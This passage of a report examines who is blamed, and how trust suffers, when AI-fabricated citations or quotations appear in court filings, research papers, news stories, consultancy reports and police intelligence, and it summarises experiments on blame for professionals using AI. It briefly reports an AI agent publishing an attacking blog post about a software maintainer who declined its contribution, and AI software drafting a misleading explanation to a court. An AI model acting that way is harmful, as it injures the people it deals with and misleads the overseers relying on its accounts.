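In Delaware, by contrast, a vice chancellor fined a lawyer at Richards Layton & Finger $2,500 but chose not to penalise the firm, according to the Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026). LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, referred itself and three of its solicitors to the solicitors' regulator after an error of its own.

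A footnote to the Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) recounts the Pinsent Masons story. According to the footnote, a junior associate accepted a statutory quotation that the firm's internal AI program had made up, and the supervising partners missed it. When the court asked about the quotation, the firm sent a misleading explanation that the software had also written. The judge found no deliberate dishonesty, but the clients had to move their case to other lawyers.

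### What judges say about public confidence

Judges often say that these errors damage trust, but they mean different kinds of trust. In *Ayinde*, the judges warned of "serious implications" for public confidence in the justice system, but their more immediate concern was that courts must be able to rely on the lawyers who appear before them without checking everything. The English barristers' code forbids conduct likely to diminish the public's trust in the profession. A regulator can punish a barrister under that rule without showing that anyone's trust has fallen.

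An Australian judge, Arran Gerrard, was more specific when he referred a lawyer from Western Australia to the state regulator over similar conduct. *Blame the chatbot* (Neilson, 2026) quotes his reasoning that the profession's reputation suffers when clients can feel that they paid for professional representation and got "an amateurish and perfunctory online search". This harm starts with a client who feels cheated, and it could happen even if every citation in the filing were real, because the client's complaint is about paying a lawyer's fee for something they could have done at home.

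Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a US federal judge in Massachusetts questioned "our collective character" after a California lawyer relied on fictitious cases in three filings. The judge generalized from one lawyer to all lawyers, which is a kind of spillover from inside the profession.

None of these remarks comes with evidence about public opinion. Judges know a lot about lawyers but have no special knowledge of what the public thinks. They also have a reason to mention public confidence, since doing so helps justify a penalty.

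Judges can report their own loss of trust first-hand. Australia's Chief Justice, Stephen Gageler, said in November 2025 that the misuse of AI had reached an "unsustainable pace" and was turning judges into "human filters" for machine-made arguments. In Georgia, a federal court ordered one lawyer to attach a sworn statement to every future filing, confirming that he had personally checked each citation and quotation. The court had previously accepted his signature alone, so it clearly trusted him less than before. This is probably the court record's best evidence about trust, and it concerns the trust judges place in lawyers.

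### When the court itself makes the error

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew orders that contained serious errors. In New Jersey, Julien Neals's opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix included invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases. In Mississippi, Henry Wingate's order pausing a state law against diversity programmes in public schools named people who were not parties to the case and quoted language that was not in the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, Neals said that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, another AI tool. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

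These cases affect trust in courts rather than in lawyers. People who lose confidence in a lawyer can hire another, but litigants cannot choose a different court, and its orders bind them even if they think badly of it. The main concern is therefore the court's legitimacy. Castel worried that a litigant might defy a ruling, and such a litigant could now point to these cases.

A trial judge in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh decided a land dispute by citing four precedents that an AI tool had invented, according to the German broadcaster DW. In February 2026, the Supreme Court of India said that basing a ruling on such citations was "misconduct" and more than an error in reaching the decision.

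The court's July 2026 judgment concerned an order by a company tribunal in Mumbai that had allowed a bank to start insolvency proceedings. The order relied on six precedents. Three had citations that don't exist, and the other three were real judgments with invented paragraphs, one of them under the wrong name. The bank said its lawyers had cited none of them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal then repeated all six. Clients depend on judges and opposing lawyers to catch a lawyer's fabricated citations, but here neither tribunal noticed the ones in the first tribunal's order.

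The Supreme Court set aside both decisions. It held that a ruling that relies on fabricated precedents is no decision in law, even if the precedents made no difference to the outcome. It therefore set aside the appeal tribunal's ruling even though the tribunal had also relied on a clause in the company's guarantee, which it thought settled the point. The court called it misconduct for an advocate to cite such material without checking it and a "serious lapse" for a judge to rely on it, and it told the Bar Council of India to work out disciplinary rules for advocates.

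This strictness could help or hurt the courts' legitimacy. It shows the public that India's highest court will not protect a lower court that used fake law. But it also sent the bank back to a tribunal it had first applied to in 2023, and it gives every losing party in India a reason to search the judgment against them for fake citations. Those searches will turn up more errors, some in rulings that were otherwise correct.

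### How common the errors are

*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, roughly estimates the error rate at one in 41,000 cases. It divides the 955 or so American cases that Charlotin had found at the time by the about 40 million cases filed in the United States since January 2023. With the October 2026 figure of 1,492, the same calculation gives about one in 27,000.

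The true rate is certainly higher, because the database includes only errors that someone caught and a court wrote about. The 40 million cases are also the wrong comparison for a lawyer's brief, because in many of them nobody files a legal argument. A random check of filings, like the audit of AI conference papers, would be much more useful than either figure.

Growing detection also makes the trend hard to interpret. Charlotin started the database only in April 2025, and he now finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated tools. Judges and opposing lawyers have also learned to look for fakes. Charlotin has built a program that checks references automatically, and in one Kansas case it found at least two hallucinations in a brief in which the court had not established any. The jump from 14 American lawyer cases in 2024 to 207 in 2025 must therefore reflect both more use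 of AI and more people looking for its mistakes, but nobody knows how much each contributed.

Better detection of fabricated citations can make the legal profession look worse, because newspaper readers see only that the number of cases has gone up. It can also make the profession more trustworthy because, as Tirole's model implies, a lawyer who expects someone to check every citation has more reason to check them first.

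## The record in research, journalism and public bodies

Fabricated citations are easier to count in research than in court filings, because scientific papers have public reference lists and a computer can check millions of references against catalogues of published work. Several teams did this in 2026. Nobody can check newspapers, consultancies or police forces in the same way, so the evidence about them consists of individual cases.

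### How many published references are invented

The broadest count comes from Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers on arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical papers. They found 95.1% of the titles in two large catalogues, then removed references to non-academic sources, repaired titles that software had misread, and looked for the rest in Google Scholar.

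Some references still had no match, but formatting errors and works missing from the catalogues had also caused this before ChatGPT existed. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the excess over the earlier rate. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers social science, law and the humanities. If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

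This method can't show that any particular reference is fake or that AI produced it. But the excess was larger in fields and papers with more signs of AI-assisted writing, so AI is the most likely explanation.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led an audit, published in the medical journal The Lancet, that looked for individual fabricated references instead. The University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references* reports that the team checked 97.1 million references in PubMed Central's open-access papers and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), one paper in 2,828 cited something that didn't exist in 2023, compared with one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

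Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central gained about 8,140 invented references in August 2025 alone, twice what the Lancet audit found in more than three years. Much of the gap probably comes from what the audit left out. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the audit covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, the codes that identify published articles, so it missed fakes without either. According to Practical Neurology, the audit team tested how often its flagged references were really fake, but not how many fakes it missed. The audit is therefore better evidence of the trend in fake references than of their total number.

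Naddaf and Quill (2026), in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, used a third method for the journal Nature. Together with a company that makes checking software, they screened just over 4,000 publications from 2025 by five large publishers and checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. In 65 of them, at least one reference seemed to cite a work that does not exist. That is about 1.6% of the sample. If the same rate holds for the roughly 7 million publications that appeared that year, more than 110,000 are affected. Checking more than 100 by hand would probably have raised the figure.

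Researchers who study language models make the same error. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Naddaf and Quill put the share of affected papers in that analysis at about 0.3% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports that the number of invented references at a leading conference on computing education rose from 3 to 17 in a year. Schwartz said in 2023 that he had never imagined a chatbot making up a case, but these researchers could hardly claim to be unaware of the risk.

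Some counts of fake references have been far too high. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdrew its own earlier finding that 17% of the citations in a set of AI survey papers could not be traced. The software had joined identifiers to the words that followed them, lost the spaces in titles, and mistaken pieces of tables for references. Badalova and Mayr tested five checking tools on 104 references, of which 33 had problems. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good references, so a journal that relied on it alone would accuse many honest authors.

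### Who cites them and who lets them through

Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that a small group of cheats was responsible for unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which at least half the references had no match grew by only 0.1 percentage points, while the share with a few unmatched references (up to 10%) grew by 3.6 points. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers his team found had only one or two fake references. Weber and Crocker found that faults are hardest to dismiss as exceptions when they are spread thinly over many members of a group.

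Researchers whose papers contain invented references differ from their colleagues in one respect, their shorter publication records. On arXiv, the last authors on these papers had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on similar papers. On SSRN, the difference was 73%, and about half had published nothing at all. An outsider could reasonably excuse them as beginners. That excuse is much weaker for PubMed Central, which holds the literature that doctors use. The difference there was 27%, and fewer than 4% had no earlier publications, so most were experienced researchers.

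A published paper has also passed editors and usually reviewers, so they share responsibility for its errors. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into the journals that published them, and 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published versions. The sample leaves out papers that journals rejected, so this figure is not the share of all fakes that journals miss. The company that worked with Naddaf and Quill finds about ten times as many suspect citations in submissions as in published papers, which suggests that publishers stop a large proportion. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, told Naddaf and Quill that she rejected a quarter of about 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

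People outside the review process often find the fabricated references that reviewers miss. A librarian discovered that 12 of the 14 references in a Springer Nature article on bowel surgery didn't exist. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, got an automatic alert that a dental journal had cited him for a work he didn't recognise. A co-author of the dental paper called it "a corrupted citation, originating from an LLM suggestion" that had slipped in during drafting. The journal corrected the paper to cite Cabanac's real preprint.

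### What journals do about it

When Topaz's team finished its audit in February 2026, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 affected papers. Only about 45 had received a retraction, a correction or any other response. Publishers may have failed to act partly because nobody had told them about the fakes.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of retractions caused by faulty or undisclosed AI use. *Learning from Retractions to Drive Prevention Strategies* (2026), from the publisher MDPI, attributes 23% of all retractions in 2025 to citation breaches. But this category includes excessive self-citation and reviewers demanding citations to their own work, and MDPI doesn't count papers with invented references separately. MDPI also explains that publishers sometimes keep retraction notices vague to avoid legal claims. *Dissecting AI-related Paper Retraction Across Countries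 and Institutions* (2026) tried to use the label for computer-generated content in the widely used Retraction Watch Database, but its headline figure of 3,974 includes retractions for every kind of reason, not only AI errors.

Editors also disagree about how journals should respond to an invented reference. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argued in The Lancet that journals should retract the paper, because authors are responsible for everything in it. Topaz would retract only when the fake references are central to the conclusions, as they may be in one paper where 18 of 30 references were fake. For one or two incidental fakes, he prefers a public correction. The ethicist David Resnik also thinks the response should depend on what the citation was supporting.

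Conferences have responded very differently to invented references. The organisers of ACL, one of the three language-technology conferences, found them in over 100 papers already accepted for 2026. They rejected all the papers after experts confirmed that each flagged citation was invented, and held the authors responsible whether or not a machine had written the references. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, also rejects papers with invented references, which it calls a breach of its ethics code. The board of NeurIPS, where the audit mentioned earlier found 53 affected papers, said it was "actively monitoring developments".

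That reply drew an angry response in *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University that uses the board's attitude to mock the whole field. Fifty-three groups of authors made the original errors, but the board's tolerant reply gave critics a reason to blame everyone in the field. A single sarcastic blog post doesn't show how common this reaction is.

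### One retraction from start to finish

In October 2025, the journal China Population and Development Studies published "Forty years of fertility transition in Hong Kong". The lead author was a PhD student at the University of Hong Kong. Paul Yip, an associate dean there, was the corresponding author, who handles communication with the journal.

Allegations soon spread online that many of the references were fake. The Star's *Journal defends work with fake AI citations amid Hong Kong university probe* (2025) puts the number at 20 or more out of 61. According to The Standard's *Non existent AI generated references trigger HKU PhD paper investigation*, the publisher, Springer Nature, first issued a correction notice on November 10, which said the authors had reported a mismatch. The Standard's *HKU PhD students paper under investigation over suspected AI generated references* reports that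 an editor's note four days later told readers the journal was investigating the references. The journal retracted the paper on December 15.

Yip apologised on behalf of himself and the student. He said that the student had used AI to help with the references without checking them, and that he had learned of the problem only from the online allegations, according to Engineering Review. The university's investigation found that the student had not disclosed the AI-generated references. RTHK's *HKU confirms fake AI citations in research paper* (2025) reports that Yip still stepped down as associate dean and left research committees of the faculty and the university, while the student faced a separate disciplinary process. The university promised more mandatory training for all its researchers and did not blame the journal or its reviewers in its statement.

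A retraction notice can put the blame on one person, as one in the Journal of Medical Ethics did. Retraction Watch's *Ethics journal retracts paper by high school student* (2026) describes a paper about AI in the drug industry whose only author was a high school student in Massachusetts. According to the May 28 notice, the author had used generative AI to "identify and understand referenced sources" and had not verified them. That explanation is true but incomplete, and a reader might wonder how an ethics journal came to publish the paper. Blaming the author protects trust in researchers, because few people would see a high school student as a typical researcher, but it does less to protect trust in the journal.

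### Two errors in the news

On May 18, 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times carried a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them didn't exist, although their listed authors were real. One was a climate novel called "Tidewater Dreams", supposedly by Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed the same supplement.

Both newspapers had bought the supplement from King Features, a syndicate owned by the media company Hearst. The syndicate had commissioned a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, who told the news site 404 Media that he had used AI for the list, had failed to check it, and was entirely to blame. King Features said he had broken its rules by not disclosing his use of AI, and stopped working with him. The Sun-Times first told readers that its newsroom had neither created nor approved the supplement. Its management later apologised, removed the supplement from the digital edition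 and said subscribers would not have to pay extra for it.

All three organisations could point to someone further down the chain, but readers had only seen the newspaper's name. Uzunogullari's experiments tested a similar situation, and consumers thought less of a brand that denied responsibility for its supplier's wrongdoing. The paper's journalists complained publicly that a supplement they had nothing to do with had damaged their work. They worried about spillover from a freelancer they had never met. The Sun-Times had also recently lost about a fifth of its staff to buyouts. A reader who blamed cost-cutting for the error would have reason to suspect other struggling newspapers too.

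In February 2026, the technology news site Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain popular plotting software. An AI agent had published a blog post attacking him after he declined its contribution. The story quoted Shambaugh saying things he had never said, and a staff member was responsible. Shambaugh noticed the false quotes himself and pointed them out publicly.

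Ken Fisher, the editor-in-chief of Ars Technica, retracted the story and apologised. He called the episode a serious failure of the site's standards, which prohibited unlabelled AI-generated material. Benj Edwards, a senior reporter who covered AI, accepted full responsibility. He said he had been working while ill, had used AI tools to help extract quotations from Shambaugh's blog, and had mistaken the resulting paraphrases for Shambaugh's actual words. He said his co-author had no part in the error. Futurism, another technology site, reported a few weeks later that Ars Technica had dismissed him.

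Edwards's error is harder to explain away than Schwartz's because of his job. If a chatbot can mislead an expert on AI, it could also mislead reporters who know less. But a reader who believed Edwards's account of an unusual day could attribute the error to illness. The site dismissed him but also publicly accepted responsibility for the failure.

### Advisers and a police force

In 2025, the Australian government paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. After the government published the review, Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment.

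In October, the government replaced the report with a corrected version, and Deloitte agreed to refund the last instalment of its fee. The new version disclosed that the firm had used an OpenAI model for some of the work. Deloitte did not publicly blame the model for the errors or name any employee, so the firm as a whole took the blame. Deloitte and the government department both maintained that the findings and recommendations still stood.

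KPMG, one of Deloitte's main competitors, published a report on AI that turned out to be full of hallucinations (Hale, 2026, *A major KPMG report on AI*). A World Bank paper on obesity contained at least 14 fake references, and South Africa withdrew its AI policy over invented sources, according to a headline collected by Retraction Watch. Clients who see the same error at several large firms and public bodies have less reason to think it is limited to one of them.

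The most serious consequences followed an error by West Midlands Police in England. In October 2025, a safety group in Birmingham barred fans of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa. It acted on advice from the police, who considered the match high-risk. Their intelligence included a report of an earlier game between Maccabi and the London club West Ham that never took place.

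The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told a committee of MPs that the force had not used AI and that the mistake came from an ordinary web search. In January 2026, he wrote to correct this. The false match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. Two days later, the home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament that she no longer had confidence in him. She had no power to dismiss him, but he retired that week.

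Guildford lost his job over more than a hallucination. Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, had reviewed the advice and found several other inaccuracies. He concluded that the police had looked for evidence to support a decision they already favoured, and had overstated the threat from the Maccabi fans while understating the threat to them. Guildford had also given Parliament wrong information about AI, although he said he had believed it at the time. Like the lawyers in *Mata*, he suffered more for what came after the error than he probably would have for the error alone.

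The case also differs from the others in whom it harmed. The Maccabi fans lost the right to attend a match, on the authority of a body they had not chosen and could not replace, whereas a Sun-Times reader lost a few minutes looking for a novel. The case therefore raises a question of legitimacy as well as trust, which helps explain why people blamed the head of the force and not only the person who typed the question into Copilot.

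### Whether anyone measured a loss of trust

No organisation in these cases succeeded in blaming the tool alone. Who was blamed depended more on the organisation's structure than on the size of the error. Where a single person had put their name to the work, as Buscaglia and Edwards had, that person lost work. Deloitte sold its review under the firm's name, and the firm paid. At the University of Hong Kong, a senior academic lost a post over references that he said a student had added.

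These are decisions by employers, clients and ministers, and they don't show what the public thought. No published study appears to have measured whether the Sun-Times or Ars Technica lost readers because of these errors, whether Deloitte lost clients, or whether people in the West Midlands came to trust their police less. Deloitte's refund settled a dispute over one contract. Mahmood said that she herself had lost confidence in one officer, and she had an inspector's report that most residents will never read.

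Even with good figures, it would be hard to tell how much an AI error had affected trust. A fall in confidence in West Midlands Police after January 2026 could be due to the hallucination, the other faults in the advice, or anger about the ban, which divided opinion before anyone knew Copilot had been used. A fall in newspaper subscriptions could be part of a decline that began decades earlier. To isolate the effect of an AI error, researchers would need to ask people the same questions before and after it, and compare those who had heard of it with similar people who had not.

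The clearest signs of lost trust again come from inside the professions. Johnston now checks for fake references in ways that she did not before 2025, and she bars authors who submit them from sending the same work to her journal again. A peer reviewer who commented under Retraction Watch's article on the Lancet audit keeps private blacklists of authors whose papers contained fabricated references, and of journals and editors who let such papers through. An anonymous comment is weak evidence about researchers in general, but this one describes distrust spilling over from an author to the journal and the editor who handled the paper.

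## Experiments on who is blamed when a professional uses AI

Vignette experiments can show how the public judges the people involved in an AI error, which court rulings and dismissals can't. Most of these experiments are about doctors, and the errors are missed diagnoses and wrong doses rather than fabricated citations, so the findings apply to cases like *Mata* only by analogy.

### What it costs to admit using AI

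People can lose trust in a professional when they learn that the professional used AI, even if nothing went wrong. This loss is the disclosure penalty. Newspaper readers usually learn about the AI use and the error from the same article, so their reaction combines the disclosure penalty with the effect of the error.

Suppose people rate a lawyer's trustworthiness at 5.0 out of 7 when she makes no error and doesn't use AI. They rate her 4.7 if she uses AI without any error, 4.2 if she makes an error of her own, and 3.7 if she passes on an error made by AI. Of the 1.3-point drop in the last case, 0.3 is the disclosure penalty, 0.8 is the effect of an ordinary error, and only 0.2 comes from the combination of AI and error. Researchers need ratings for all four versions of the story to separate these effects.

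In January 2025, Reis and colleagues (2025) showed 1,276 American adults made-up online advertisements for doctors, according to Open Minds' *Public Has Negative Perceptions Of AI Use In Health Care Settings*. Some said the doctor used AI, and others didn't mention it. People rated the doctors who used AI as less competent, less trustworthy and less empathetic, whether the AI helped with diagnosis, treatment or administration.

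The result for administration is the most surprising, because a doctor who uses AI for paperwork may diagnose patients exactly as before. People may have taken any mention of AI as a sign that a doctor cuts corners or has less time for patients. They also knew nothing else about these doctors. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years has much better evidence, and might hardly react to the news that the doctor uses AI.

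News organisations face a similar penalty when they disclose their use of AI. In tests by Trusting News, an American project that helps newsrooms earn trust, 94% of people wanted journalists to disclose their use of AI, but 42% trusted a story less when it carried such a disclosure. Toff and Simon (2023), in *"Or They Could Just Not Use It?"*, found that Americans considered news labelled as AI-generated less trustworthy, even though they didn't rate the articles as less accurate or less fair. The effect was concentrated among people who already trusted the news more and knew more about journalism. It largely disappeared when the article listed its sources.

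The amount of detail in an AI disclosure may also affect trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 readers saw news stories with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one. Trust fell only with the detailed version, although about two-thirds of the readers said they preferred detailed disclosures. These results are tentative because the sample was so small.

The penalty gives professionals a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Marco Buscaglia, for example, did not disclose it when he compiled his summer reading list for the Chicago Sun-Times. But if an error later reveals the use of AI, readers learn about the error and the concealment together, and the concealment gives them a reason to doubt the writer's integrity as well as their skill.

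### When the expert is wrong and the AI is right

Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, separately measured trust in the expert, the AI, and the two as a team. Each of the 157 participants played a student planning a course schedule with an academic adviser. The participants could not check the advice, so they depended on the adviser in the way Hardwig describes.

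Each participant saw one of six versions. In three, the student chose a course that broke the rules and the adviser at first failed to notice. The adviser then discovered the problem in one of three ways: by looking in a rule book, by asking an AI assistant to check, or when an assistant monitoring the conversation alerted the adviser. The other three versions had the same arrangements but no mistake. In all six, the student ended up with a valid schedule.

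The mistake still greatly reduced trust in the adviser. Without AI, the adviser's average trustworthiness rating on a scale from 1 to 100 was 84.6 with no mistake and 63.9 with one (d = 1.03, a large effect). When the adviser asked the AI for a check, the averages were 83.3 and 67.3 (d = 0.74). Across all six versions, the mistake accounted for about 12% of the variation in these ratings.

Among the 109 people who saw a version with AI, those who watched the AI catch the mistake did not trust it significantly more than those who watched it find nothing wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that people may have seen the check as a routine procedure rather than an act of judgement, since the AI gave no explanation or confidence level. Trust in the adviser and AI as a team fell on two of three measures, but by less than trust in the adviser did.

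People may have judged the adviser less harshly for a mistake when AI was involved. On a 1-to-7 scale, their willingness to use the same adviser again was 2.0 points lower after a mistake without AI, 1.2 points lower when the adviser had asked the AI to check, and 0.6 points lower when the AI was monitoring automatically. Other measures mostly followed the same order. But the differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant, and the experiment was too small to detect modest ones.

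The mistake damaged the adviser's perceived expertise most, accounting for 13% of the variation in expertise ratings, compared with 6% for integrity and 4% for benevolence. That makes sense for an honest oversight that the adviser corrected at once. Schwartz and LoDuca kept defending their fake cases for weeks, so people who read about them may have judged their integrity much more harshly.

Participants also disagreed more about the expertise of an adviser who had made a mistake. The standard deviation of their ratings was 1.30 after a mistake and 0.86 without one. Some participants evidently forgave the adviser and others did not, so the average rating describes neither group very well.

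A second experiment, by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), applied the same design to medicine. 166 people imagined having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg, and watched a video of the technician at work. In half the versions, the technician made two errors, losing sight of the vein or producing a poor image. A reference book or an AI system revealed each error, and the technician repeated that part of the scan until it was satisfactory.

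The researchers tested the effect of errors only after combining these answers with those from the advising experiment, for a total of 323 people. Errors lowered all eight measures of how people saw the expert. Trust in the expert, for example, fell from 79.3 to 68.2 on a 100-point scale. Errors had practically no effect on trust in the AI and no significant effect on trust in the team.

The combined figures may overstate the fall in trust in the ultrasound experiment. Based on the averages for each condition, trust fell by about 15 points in the advising experiment but only about 7 in the ultrasound one. Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two settings (p = 0.083), though a larger experiment might well find one.

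The ultrasound experiment also complicates the disclosure penalty, because visible AI made the professional look better. Participants rated the technician's expertise at 4.6 out of 7 when there was no AI, 5.0 when the technician asked the AI for help, and 5.7 when the AI monitored the scan automatically. A few participants said that asking for help made the technician seem unsure or inexperienced, whereas automatic monitoring seemed like a safeguard. Others thought that asking was conscientious.

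However, the comparison is a little unfair to the technician who worked without AI, because that technician stopped twice to consult a book in front of the patient. The AI system may have looked good mainly in comparison with the book. Earlier findings are also mixed. Kim and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Shaffer and colleagues in which patients thought less of doctors who used computerised diagnostic support, and a 2015 study by Brooks and colleagues in which asking for advice made people seem more competent.

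In both experiments, the human made the mistake and the AI helped to correct it, whereas in *Mata* the AI made the mistake and the humans failed to catch it. The experiments therefore can't show how much trust people lose in an AI tool when it hallucinates. They do show that people hold a mistake against the expert they are dealing with even when the final result is correct, and that having an AI system in the background does little to reduce that blame. A professional who files invented cases in court would probably lose at least as much trust as these experts lost over a mistake that did no harm.

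### When a hospital's AI is involved in harm

In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied how people react to the doctor's employer. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, where one of the researchers works, their first study compared reactions to adverse events (injuries caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease) when people attributed them to AI, to a human doctor or to both. People held the hospital more responsible for the same harm, and were more likely to say they would take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was.

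The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI system to work together. In the first, the AI did the main task and the doctor had only a limited role in overseeing it. In the second, the AI produced a result, which the doctor then reviewed or built on. In the third, which the researchers call interactive collaboration, the doctor made an independent assessment and combined it with the AI's findings. Interactive collaboration led people to hold the hospital significantly less responsible and made them less likely to say they would complain.

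Yeun Joon Kim, one of the researchers, attributes the harsher reactions to a bias against algorithms, since people tend to think that AI can't diagnose their particular condition. But people may also have had a good reason not to focus on the doctor, because the hospital chose the AI system and decided how much doctors would supervise it. A doctor who misreads a scan alone seems to bear most of the responsibility, but if an AI system misreads it with hardly any supervision, the person most responsible may be whoever decided to run the hospital that way.

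By this reasoning, people would blame a law firm more if AI drafts its filings and a lawyer glances at them than if its lawyers do their own research and use AI to add to it. LoDuca's light reading of the *Mata* filing was closer to the first arrangement. But close involvement might not protect a lawyer from blame as well as it protects a hospital. A lawyer who works through every argument has more chances to notice that a case doesn't exist, so failing to notice looks worse.

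Holding a hospital responsible is also different from distrusting it. Someone might expect a hospital to pay for the harm and still go there for their next operation, perhaps because it paid promptly.

Patients interviewed about AI want a person to be responsible for it. For *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, Koshmanova, Kirkove and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 prostate cancer patients at a Belgian hospital and interviewed 16 patients and 11 physicians. The interviewees consistently placed responsibility on physicians and found errors by AI less acceptable than errors by physicians. One patient said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians were less comfortable with this because they would be responsible for software they could not inspect or change.

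That is a small group from one hospital, and 86% of the surveyed patients already trusted health care institutions. Still, their view helps make sense of Choi and colleagues' results. If people think AI errors are especially hard to accept and someone must answer for them, they will look for a responsible human, and the hospital is the obvious candidate when the doctor was barely involved.

### When a radiologist overrules the AI

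Juries often decide whether a doctor was at fault in American malpractice cases, so researchers have asked members of the public to act as jurors in imaginary cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 participants read about a radiologist who had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and another who had missed an abnormality in a patient's chest.

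One group read versions that didn't mention AI. The others learned that an AI system had also examined the scan, and whether it had found the abnormality. Some of them also learned how often the system made errors. In the brain case, the share of participants who sided with the patient was:

- just over 56% when there was no AI
- 50% when the AI had missed the bleed too
- nearly 75% when the AI had found it
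- about 33% when the AI had missed it and participants knew its false omission rate, which is how often its "nothing found" results are wrong

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the standard for judging it changed. When the AI found the bleed, participants could conclude that a careful radiologist would have found it too. When the AI also missed it, participants who knew that such systems miss some bleeds could conclude that this one was hard to see.

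Bernstein, quoted by Brown University, says people often fall into the trap of "thinking that AI is magic and gets everything perfect." Telling people about AI's errors made them more sympathetic to a radiologist who contradicted it.

The same information would probably have the opposite effect for lawyers. A radiologist who overrules an AI system can point to its errors as a reason for not relying on it, but a lawyer who copies a citation from a chatbot has relied on it completely. That lawyer would look more careless to people who know more about hallucinations.

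The closest legal equivalent to the overruled AI is an automatic citation checker. If a firm's checker flags a case as untraceable and the lawyer cites it anyway, Bernstein's results suggest that people would judge the lawyer more harshly than one whose firm had no checker. As checkers become more common, clients may also start to blame lawyers who didn't use one.

Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes later research by the same team, using the same imaginary case. The team found that the way AI fits into the radiologist's work can reduce perceived liability.

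### When a doctor follows bad advice

Two experiments have tested how people judge a doctor who follows AI advice that turns out to be wrong. This is the nearest medical equivalent to a lawyer who accepts a citation fabricated by an AI system and files it.

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment with a nationally representative sample of Americans, recruited in March 2020. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used AI to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or an unusual dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

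The doctor who accepted standard advice got the highest average rating (5.77), followed by the doctor who accepted unusual advice (5.09), the one who rejected unusual advice (4.55) and the one who rejected standard advice (3.87). These averages exclude about a third of the 2,060 people who finished the survey, because they failed comprehension questions. Including them did not change the pattern.

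Doctors who gave the same dose and caused the same harm scored 1.22 points higher when the AI had recommended that dose. A doctor who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 if the AI had recommended it and 4.55 if the AI had advised against it (d = 0.76). A doctor who gave the unusual dose scored 5.09 with the AI's support and 3.87 without it (d = 0.67).

The result is encouraging for professionals who follow AI, because the AI's advice was wrong in both versions where the doctor accepted it. Tobia and colleagues conclude that people may not be strongly averse to doctors who accept an AI tool's advice, even when it is wrong.

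Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, after ChatGPT had made chatbots familiar. Among 1,202 Americans, the four ratings fell in the same order as in 2020, but the AI's support raised the rating by only 0.42 points for either dose (d of about 0.26), a third of the earlier increase.

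The second experiment used a different recruitment company and slightly different wording, which might explain part of the change, so the change doesn't clearly show that Americans had learned not to treat AI as an excuse. The experiment also took place before most of the court cases in Charlotin's database, and people's judgments may have changed again since then.

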